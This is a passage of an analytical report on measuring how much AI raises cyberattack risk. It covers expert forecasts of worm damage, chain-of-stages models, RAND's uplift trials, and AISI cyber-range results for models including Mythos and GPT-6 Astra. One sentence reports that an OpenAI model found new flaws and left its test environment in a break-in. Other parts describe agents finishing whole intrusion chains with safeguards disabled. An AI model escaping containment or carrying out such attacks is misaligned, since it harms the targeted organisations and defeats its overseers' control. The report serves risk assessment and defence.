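Capability is itself a short chain, because an attacker has to develop an elite exploit and then complete the other tasks needed to make a worm. Halstead and Righetti, cybersecurity experts, and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of completing each step with 12 months of effort. Each cell lists their estimates as Halstead and Righetti / median expert / median superforecaster.

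| Attacker | Developing elite exploits | The other tasks, given the exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Lone professional | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

All three groups consider exploits the harder part, but they agree partly because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards those of the respondents where the evidence was ambiguous.

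The other tasks are not easy for weaker attackers. By the paper's figures, a team of ten has a headroom of 3 at those tasks, so AI that doubled its chance of completing them would add as much capability as AI that doubled its chance of developing an exploit. If AI raised a lone professional's chance of developing an exploit from 0.1 to 25 per cent and did nothing else, capability would rise from 0.008 to 2 per cent, an uplift of 250. The bottleneck would then be the other tasks, which the professional would have only an 8 per cent chance of completing. If the median expert is right that lone professionals have almost no chance of completing those tasks, such AI would help hardly any of them. Halstead and Righetti point out that AI able to write exploits would probably help with the rest of the worm too, since both require coding.

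In the model, all attackers of one type are also equally capable, so either every lone professional can launch a worm or none can. Suppose 50 of them would release a worm if they could, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being able to. The chance that at least one is able is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent, but the model's estimate would be 2 per cent. The survey respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

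### The leak of 2017

The main evidence for the bottleneck is what Halstead and Righetti call a natural experiment. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, including elite exploits, that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). WannaCry, which North Korea launched in May, used one of these exploits, and NotPetya, which Russia launched in June, used two. In the dataset Halstead and Righetti consulted, these are the only major worm attacks since 2009.

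NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year developing the exploit in WannaCry. North Korea had an early version of the rest of the worm about three months before the attack, though nobody knows how many people worked on it or for how long.

Another possible explanation for the timing is that Russia, and perhaps North Korea, already had elite exploits but saved them for spying, because an exploit soon loses its value once an attacker uses it in a worm. The leaked exploits were about to lose their value anyway, since Microsoft had released a fix in March. If so, the leak gave these states exploits they were willing to lose rather than a new ability, and the bottleneck had been their reluctance to use up valuable exploits. Russia had also begun work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, before the public leak.

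For lone hackers, the leak is better evidence that the other tasks are hard. It gave them elite exploits, and they far outnumber states, but the two destructive worms that followed both came from states. Someone of unknown skill also released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools but had no destructive component. Lone hackers may instead have run out of time as more users installed Microsoft's fix. AI that could find new flaws would give them more time.

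Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, which also suggests that such exploits are hard to develop. If thousands of lone professionals could write them, the extra supply would push prices down. But these prices don't show that the other tasks are easy.

Expert reviewers of the study suggested that a worm might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, for instance by combining several weaker ones. An AI company that tested its models only for elite exploits could miss their ability to help attackers build such a worm.

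### What the two approaches found

Halstead and Righetti surveyed their respondents twice. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 8 experts and 13 superforecasters, and the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 4 experts and 13 superforecasters. Everyone received a 16-page version of the report without Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. Unlike SaferAI's experts, the respondents did not discuss their answers with one another. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report.

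The first survey covered both the model's factors and the overall risk. The second covered only capability and willingness, over 12 months instead of three. Halstead and Righetti supplied their own range for damage per attack, from $1 billion to $150 billion.

In the model, AI that met the scenario's conditions would raise expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The table shows the median answers to the direct questions, first without such AI and then with it. We calculated the first figure in each cell of the top row from the published ratios.

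| Direct question about 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | 12%, then 41% | 5%, then 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion, then $67 billion | $10 billion, then $33 billion |

The four ratios run from 3 to 4.5, which Halstead and Righetti summarise as a rise of roughly three to five times. The dollar amounts agree less well. Halstead and Righetti assume that a major attack costs $10 billion to $100 billion. On that assumption, the chances without AI give expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. If AI multiplies these by 3.5 and 3, the increases are about $6 billion and $2 billion, both within the model's range. But the answers about all worms imply increases of $52 billion and $23 billion.

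Those answers seem too high even before AI is added. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which averages less than $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. Halstead and Righetti consider baselines of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. Smaller worms could account for some of the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to do most of the damage.

The question's format may have contributed. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage, and the organisers used these to calculate an expected total, which each respondent could then change. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. A 35 per cent chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $350 million. A respondent who wrote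 0.1 per cent when 0.01 per cent would have seemed just as reasonable could therefore have added billions of dollars to the total.

The agreement on ratios is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same people answered both direct questions after reading the same briefing. The survey also can't show which approach is more accurate, since nobody has observed the damage in the AI scenario.

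### Has AI already reached the scenario?

The study's summary gives median forecasts for the scenario of 2031 from the experts and 2029 from the superforecasters, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say both groups' forecasts now look conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

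Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had reached the scenario when they finished the study in mid-2026, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. The exploits Anthropic had described came from expert teams with large computing budgets, and none met every part of the study's definition. But Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would be enough.

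GPT-6 Astra's results don't settle the question. Its exploits against a hardened browser would not count as elite if the victim had to open the file that triggers them. The scenario also assumes an AI that never refuses, unlike Astra. And a developer's demonstration doesn't show what a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do in three months.

The damage estimates apply only if AI reaches the scenario, so an error about the date does not make them wrong. But they may be outdated if defenders have improved since the respondents made them.

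### The case for asking directly

In a discussion with SaferAI on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger guessed that asking experts directly for annual damage would give better predictions than multiplying their estimates for each stage, especially if the experts knew more about the AI than its benchmark scores. Experts estimating the total could allow for effects that multiplying the stages leaves out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, their number could rise sharply. Heavy losses could then lead victims to improve their defences or governments to intervene, and attackers might run out of easy targets.

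SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. If asked for the total, they would have to model all the effects in their heads, and each might picture a different scenario. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from and where experts disagree. SaferAI conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained from the narrow questions, and that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they were static.

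SaferAI had also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger called this a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might disagree about the total only because they imagined different scenarios.

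Both sides have a point about growth in attacks. SaferAI's experts can allow for higher profits when they estimate the number of groups and attempts, but not for better defences. Suppose AI makes each attempt 1.63 times as likely to succeed, as in the small-company ransomware model. If higher profits also lead to 30 per cent more attempts, successful attacks rise by a factor of 2.12. If defenders then cut the success rate by a quarter, the factor falls to 1.59. A model that ignored both responses would give 1.63, which is close only because the two errors nearly cancel.

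The worm survey gives each side some support. Several respondents mentioned a dangerous period before defenders catch up, so people do consider how defenders will respond when asked for the overall risk. GovAI's formula, by contrast, leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. But the direct estimates of total damage were the least plausible answers in the study. The questions about factors also revealed a disagreement that a total would have hidden. Some experts gave states like North Korea a 1 to 5 per cent chance of being able to develop elite exploits, and several others gave them more than 50 per cent.

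The better approach also depends on what the estimate is for. The aims of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* include setting limits on risk and helping security teams decide which defences to improve first. A security team needs to know which factors matter, which a total alone doesn't show. A policymaker who wants to limit annual damage needs a roughly correct total, even if nobody can say exactly how each stage contributes.

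### Does breaking a question down improve the answer?

SaferAI supported its preference for narrow questions with a textbook, *Uncertain Judgments*, that cites studies from 1988 to 1996. SaferAI acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to its kind of model. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts improves accuracy in some cases. They also cite research in which simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse. Adding factors to a model means making more choices that outsiders can't easily check, and creates more chances for the factors to be correlated.

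*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to the problem of predicting attackers, because it concerned other people's decisions. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain forecast three decisions, including whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election within 30 days. They first gave a direct probability, then estimated May's chance of winning and how high that chance would have to be for her to call one.

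Gomez and colleagues combined the two later answers using four rules. One rule set the probability that May would call an election at 100% if the estimated chance of winning was above the required level, and at 0% if it was below. Its forecasts were less accurate than the direct ones, while the other three rules, which gave less extreme probabilities, were more accurate.

The result only modestly supports SaferAI's approach. All the scores depend on the outcomes of three decisions, and about half of the combined forecasts did worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent. Combining the answers also seemed to help the worst forecasters and harm the best. One of the three successful rules can only produce probabilities between 27 and 73 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding extreme answers. Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of stages tends instead to produce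 an extreme answer, close to zero.

After answering the narrow questions, participants could revise their direct forecasts. About 30 per cent did, and their new forecasts were more accurate on average. This favours asking experts about the parts first and then letting them judge the total. Roger likewise wanted better data on narrow questions to inform a broader judgement, not to multiply together.

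### When attackers respond to defences

The objection that a product ignores attackers' choices predates AI risk models. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a formula behind several methods of setting priorities for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists. In the formula, threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. SaferAI's and GovAI's models have much the same form.

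Cox objects, among other things, that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings. Suppose a successful attack on either of two sites would cost $100 million. In any year, the first site has a 40 per cent chance of an attack, which would succeed half the time, so its expected loss is $20 million. The second site has an average attack chance of 30 per cent and an average success rate of 50 per cent, so the formula puts its expected loss at $15 million. But in half of all years the second site is badly guarded, and attackers notice. In those years it has a 55 per cent chance of an attack and a 90 per cent success rate, compared with 5 and 10 per cent in the other years. Its true expected loss is $25 million, so it needs protection more than the first site.

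Attackers can also change targets in response to the defender's decision. Suppose that attacks on each of two other sites succeed half the time, and that a successful attack costs $100 million at the first site and $80 million at the second. If 80 per cent of attacks are on the first site, as in the past, the expected loss is $48 million per attack. If new guards cut the success rate at the first site to 10 per cent, the formula gives an expected loss of $16 million, a saving of $32 million per attack. But if attackers all switch to the second site, the expected loss is $40 million, and the guards save only $8 million per attack.

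Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. This adds structure, so it doesn't support asking experts for a single total. The model also requires the defender to know what attackers want and believe. In the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, only the rule that assumed people always choose their best option did worse than direct forecasts. A model of attackers' responses should therefore allow for mistakes, both by the attackers and by whoever estimates their aims.

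SaferAI hopes to ask experts for both the parts and the total in future, and use the totals to find where its breakdown of the risk is unrealistic. So far it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. If the experts' total were several times higher than the product of their answers for the parts, SaferAI could ask them what the model leaves out and add it.

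## What do trials and multi-stage tests show?

Criminals don't publish their failures, so the closest check on experts' estimates is to watch volunteers and AI systems attempt whole attack chains under controlled conditions. In 2025, volunteers with AI help got further in the early stages, but the number who finished did not clearly rise. By 2026, AI systems working alone were finishing chains that nearly all the volunteers had failed to finish.

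### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains covering network operations, operating systems and software flaws. Half could use leading AI models of the time, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without AI.

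In general, AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background.

A trial of this size can miss large effects. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and their completion rate was 20 per cent without AI and 38 per cent with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain would run from −2 to 38 percentage points. The difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would be even less certain.

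Aguirre and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained more because of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most. The same pattern could also arise because technical participants had less room to improve. If AI multiplied everyone's odds of finishing by about 2.5, the novices' completion rate would rise from 20 to 38 per cent, but the technical participants' rate would rise only from 90 to about 96 per cent.

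Results from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. But agents were not randomly assigned, and the 120 teams that used them, out of 1,078, may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 36 challenges were also separate, so a team that failed one could still go on to the next.

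### Early gains that did not reach the end

Novices in the RAND trial gained the most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than a boost at every step.

This can be consistent with the product rule. If AI doubles the share of people who pass the first question, the share who finish also doubles only if the later stage probabilities stay the same. Those probabilities may fall, because the people who pass the first question only with help are probably weaker than those who pass it alone.

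Suppose 40 out of 100 novices pass the first question without AI, and 20 of them finish. With AI, 80 pass it. If the extra 40 are as able as the original 40, 40 people finish, twice as many as without AI (an uplift of 2). If only a tenth of the extra 40 finish, the total is 24, an uplift of 1.2. With 39 novices in each group, a trial would have about an even chance of detecting the first uplift and almost no chance of detecting the second. The trial's results are therefore compatible with early gains either carrying through in full or mostly disappearing.

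The first question also may not have been an easy stage. For someone who has never attacked a computer, getting started may be the step most likely to end the attempt. If so, the AI was helping novices at their hardest step, and the trial provides little evidence about help at stages that attackers already find easy.

Aguirre and colleagues mention motivation, which has no obvious place in a chain model. A person who gives up and a person who lacks the skill both count as failures at the same stage, though encouragement might help only the first. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

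The harder chains give even less evidence about how stages combine, because almost nobody finished them. If 1 per cent of people could finish a chain without AI and 2 per cent could with it, there would be a 46 per cent chance that none of the 78 or so people without AI finished, and a 21 per cent chance that none of those with AI did. The trial could therefore easily miss a doubling. Still, the near-absence of finishers shows that these AI models did not turn most participants into capable attackers, even though there was almost unlimited room for improvement.

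AI may also have saved time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI finished 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI finished 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so the novices who finished with AI may have been less skilled than those who finished without it. If so, the true time saving for a given person would be larger.

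Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured something closer to the help an ordinary user would get from a public model than to the unrestricted AI that SaferAI assumes in its models.

A biology trial found a similar pattern. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that made up one workflow. About four of those with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the workflow, compared with about five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A further analysis suggested that AI probably helped people get through intermediate steps. Early progress without more completions is therefore not unique to hacking, but this trial also had very few finishers.

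### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND later gave the trial's challenges to AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

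The models were newer than those in the trial, and the AI did the work itself instead of advising a person. The results can't separate the effects of these two changes, but they do show how quickly an estimate based on people using chatbots can go out of date. A person acting on AI advice can fail at any stage for lack of skill, and an agent removes that source of failure from all the stages at once. An analyst who had carefully measured the uplift from chatbots at each stage would not have predicted this.

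Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had left on the target. If an attack has two stages with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, one attempt in ten succeeds. But if the first attacker passes stage one, fails at stage two and leaves that progress in place, the next attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 10. Help at the first stage can therefore benefit a later attacker, even if the attempt it was meant for fails.

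### AI agents on simulated networks

AISI's tests come closer to a full intrusion. They use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks and defences. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from exploring a company network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial site.

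AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
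| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, a difference of one success means little. Even the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent could easily produce either result.

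These runs start with the attacker inside the network, so they leave out the break-in, the stage at which many real attacks fail. The two ranges also have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 3 per cent chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps, a 60 per cent success rate would fall to 23 per cent.

### Do failures cluster at one step?

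Mythos Preview's April version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. This understates its chance of passing each step it attempted, because a run that stops at step 12 never attempts the next 20. If the chance of passing each step were only 22/32, about six runs in a million would complete all 32 steps, but the model completed them in three runs out of ten.

If every step has the same chance r of success and a run ends at its first failure, the average number of steps completed is r + r² + … + r³², and the chance of completing the range is r³². An average of 22 steps implies that r is about 97.6 per cent. The same calculation works for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, and for GPT-5.5, which averaged about 22 according to The Decoder.

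| Model | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Predicted completions in 10 runs | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

The product rule with equal steps, which assumes failures are spread evenly, predicts about 11 completions in total, and there were 6. This is far closer than the naive calculation, but the rule still seems to predict too many completions. The failed runs must have got further than it implies. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, whereas the rule predicts 13.

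One explanation is that the hardest steps come late. In the extreme case, all seven runs could have stopped at a single obstacle after step 18, which the model passes three times in ten. That would produce the same average and the same number of completions. Perfecting the other 31 steps would then not raise the completion rate, whereas perfecting any 31 steps would more than double it if the chance of success were 97.6 per cent at every step.

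Another explanation is that runs reached the limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model may fail a test only because it ran out of budget. They found that newer models tend to benefit more from large budgets, so a test with a tight limit can understate progress.

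When the stages of an attack share one token budget, savings at the early steps can determine whether the late ones succeed. Suppose a model needs 60 million tokens for the early steps and 50 million for the late ones, and the total exceeds its budget. Every attempt will run out of tokens during the late steps, so those will look like the bottleneck. If AI developers halve the tokens needed for the early steps, the whole attack needs only 80 million, which fits the budget, and it succeeds. The success rate per attempt rises from zero to 100%, even though the model never failed at the early steps.

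However, completing the early steps with few tokens doesn't always lead to success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. It reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI points out that such a result can't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Because these results are an average of ten runs, they also can't show whether all the runs stopped at about the same step.

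AISI reports that the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the Cooling Tower network. The specialised industrial equipment that makes the range distinctive was therefore not the bottleneck for that model.

### Can scores on separate tasks predict the whole chain?

The calculation above works backwards from whole runs. SaferAI's approach instead requires a way to estimate performance on a chain from performance on separate tasks.

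Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of AISI's separate expert-level tasks and completed The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in 3 of 10 attempts. At the 73 per cent rate, it would have a 28 per cent chance of completing four such tasks in a row, which is close to its result on The Last Ones, but about a 4 in 100,000 chance of completing 32. The prediction depends almost entirely on how many of the 32 steps are as hard as an expert-level task, which can't be determined from the two scores.

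Very high scores on separate tasks don't guarantee success on a multi-stage test. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest separate tasks on every attempt. Each would take a human expert at least eight hours. The newer version still failed to complete The Last Ones, a multi-stage test, in four of ten runs. Something other than the difficulty of individual tasks probably contributed to those failures.

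The security company Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* around whole attack scenarios because models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Multiplying a model's scores on the separate tasks would therefore overestimate its chance of completing the whole attack. Chances to retry or go around an obstacle would make the estimate too low.

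In Irregular's results, the product of the three skill scores was higher than the long-scenario score for GPT-5.6 Sol (41 per cent against 27) but lower for its successor, GPT-6 Astra (52 against 59). The scenarios are not simply the three skills in sequence, so the figures need not match. But multiplying the skill scores would underestimate the uplift between the two models.

Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 separate challenges at least once, but this score can overstate how reliably it solves them. A model that solves a task half the time has a 97 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five tries. Analysts who multiply scores across stages need the success rate for a single try, unless the attacker could also try five times without being caught.

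Labels such as "easy" and "hard" are a poor substitute for measured success rates. On Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, Sol, the older model, succeeded 14 per cent of the time in the easy category and 17 per cent in the hard one. Astra succeeded 63 and 39 per cent of the time. The largest improvement was on challenges labelled easy, because Sol usually failed them and so had plenty of room to improve.

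### A hardened network

AISI's newest range is Zero Energy, the simulated company network described earlier that has no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

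The product of Irregular's three skill scores would suggest that Sol succeeds about four fifths as often as GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy is a different and harder test, but the contrast shows how badly short tasks can predict performance on a long one. Sol may have faced one stage it could not pass at all, or its general ability may have been slightly too low at many stages, so that small gains at each multiplied into a large overall gain.

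A model that succeeds in all 12 runs may still have a true success rate below 100 per cent. With a true rate of 78 per cent, it would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. But even a 78 per cent chance of completing six equally hard stages requires a success rate of about 96 per cent at each stage, so there is little room for improvement on this range.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the same measured success rate per attempt as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (an uplift factor of exactly 1), but it was faster and cheaper. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The same money therefore buys about two and a half times as many attempts.

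An error in the setup also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into its outer machines. The result is therefore better evidence about the later stages than about getting in. It also shows an attacker bypassing a stage the designers thought was necessary.

The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion. Zorz notes that, unlike real companies' networks, it was also small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results show that a model with its safeguards disabled can complete a long chain against good static defences, but not how often it would do so against a team monitoring the network.

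AISI also reports that an AI model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a real system could reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A chain model starts with the stages already listed, so it leaves out the work of discovering that they fit together. AI help with that work could create an attack that the chain model doesn't include.

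### Real campaigns

In real attacks, AI has moved from helping at separate stages to carrying out most of the chain. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by an American defence contractor, traces the change through three cases:

- In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work.
- In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, an OpenAI model found new flaws and left its test environment, and no human attacker took part at any stage.
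- By mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in one Asian country.

According to Booz Allen, people now intervene in much of an intrusion only at critical decision points, but those decisions can still limit the attacker. If an operator has to make the same kind of judgement for every target, poor judgement will lower the chance of success across the whole campaign, however well the AI performs between decisions.

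In Anthropic's study of accounts, criminals used AI mostly at the early stages, so these cases are not typical. A few attackers may hand the whole chain to AI while most still ask it for help with the stages before the attack begins.

The cases show which stages AI can carry out, but we can't use them to estimate the probability of success at each stage, because investigators study only intrusions that were noticed and got far enough to matter. One successful break-in at Hugging Face could have come from ten opportunities or ten thousand. A report that AI attacked several organisations doesn't give a success rate unless it also includes how many of them the attackers got into and the stage at which the other attempts ended.

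### What would test the product rule?

Experiments can test two assumptions that modellers add to the product rule: that they can measure stages separately and multiply the results, and that helping at one stage doesn't change the probabilities of success at the others. Experiments can't refute the rule itself, because it is true by definition when each stage's probability is conditional on success at all the earlier stages.

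To test whether the stages are separable, AISI could start some runs at the beginning of a cyber range and others halfway through, with the earlier steps already completed. If the stages are separable, a model that starts halfway should finish as often as one that got there by itself. The model that got there by itself might do better because it has learned about the network, or worse because it has used up tokens and left traces. AISI would need to repeat the test with different token budgets to tell these effects apart.

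To test the second assumption, evaluators need to help attackers at an easy stage only. Suppose 80 per cent of attackers pass an easy stage and 25 per cent of those then pass a hard one, so 20 per cent finish. If evaluators let every attacker skip the easy stage, the product rule with a fixed second probability predicts that 25 per cent will finish. But if the attackers who would have failed the easy stage can never pass the hard one, still only 20 per cent will finish.

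Reliably distinguishing a 20 per cent success rate from a 25 per cent one takes about 1,100 attempts in each group. The total of 2,200 is 14 times the number of people in RAND's trial. A test of that size is more realistic with AI agents. By AISI's figures, a run on The Last Ones with the full token budget cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so 2,200 runs would cost about $187,000. Cheaper models would reduce the cost, but their failures would be informative only if they got far enough through the test.

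AISI could run a smaller version of this test by correcting the setup error in Zero Energy and running the same models again. If getting past the outer machines does not affect the later stages, the new completion rate should equal the old one multiplied by the chance of getting past those machines. A larger fall would suggest that breaking in properly makes the later stages harder, perhaps by using up time or triggering the automated protection.

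A trial of people using AI could give some participants help only with the early questions, some only with the late ones, some with both and some with neither. If the effects multiply, the uplift from both kinds of help should equal the product of the two separate uplifts. The organisers would need a chain that a fair number of people can finish without AI, since too few people finished RAND's harder chains to allow a comparison.

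Measuring AI's effect in real campaigns would require counting the targets at every stage, including those that resisted the attack, separately for attacks with and without AI. AI companies can see some failed attempts in their users' records, and defenders can see others in their own records. Neither can reliably follow an attack from the first request to the final theft, so they would have to match their records to find out where it stopped.
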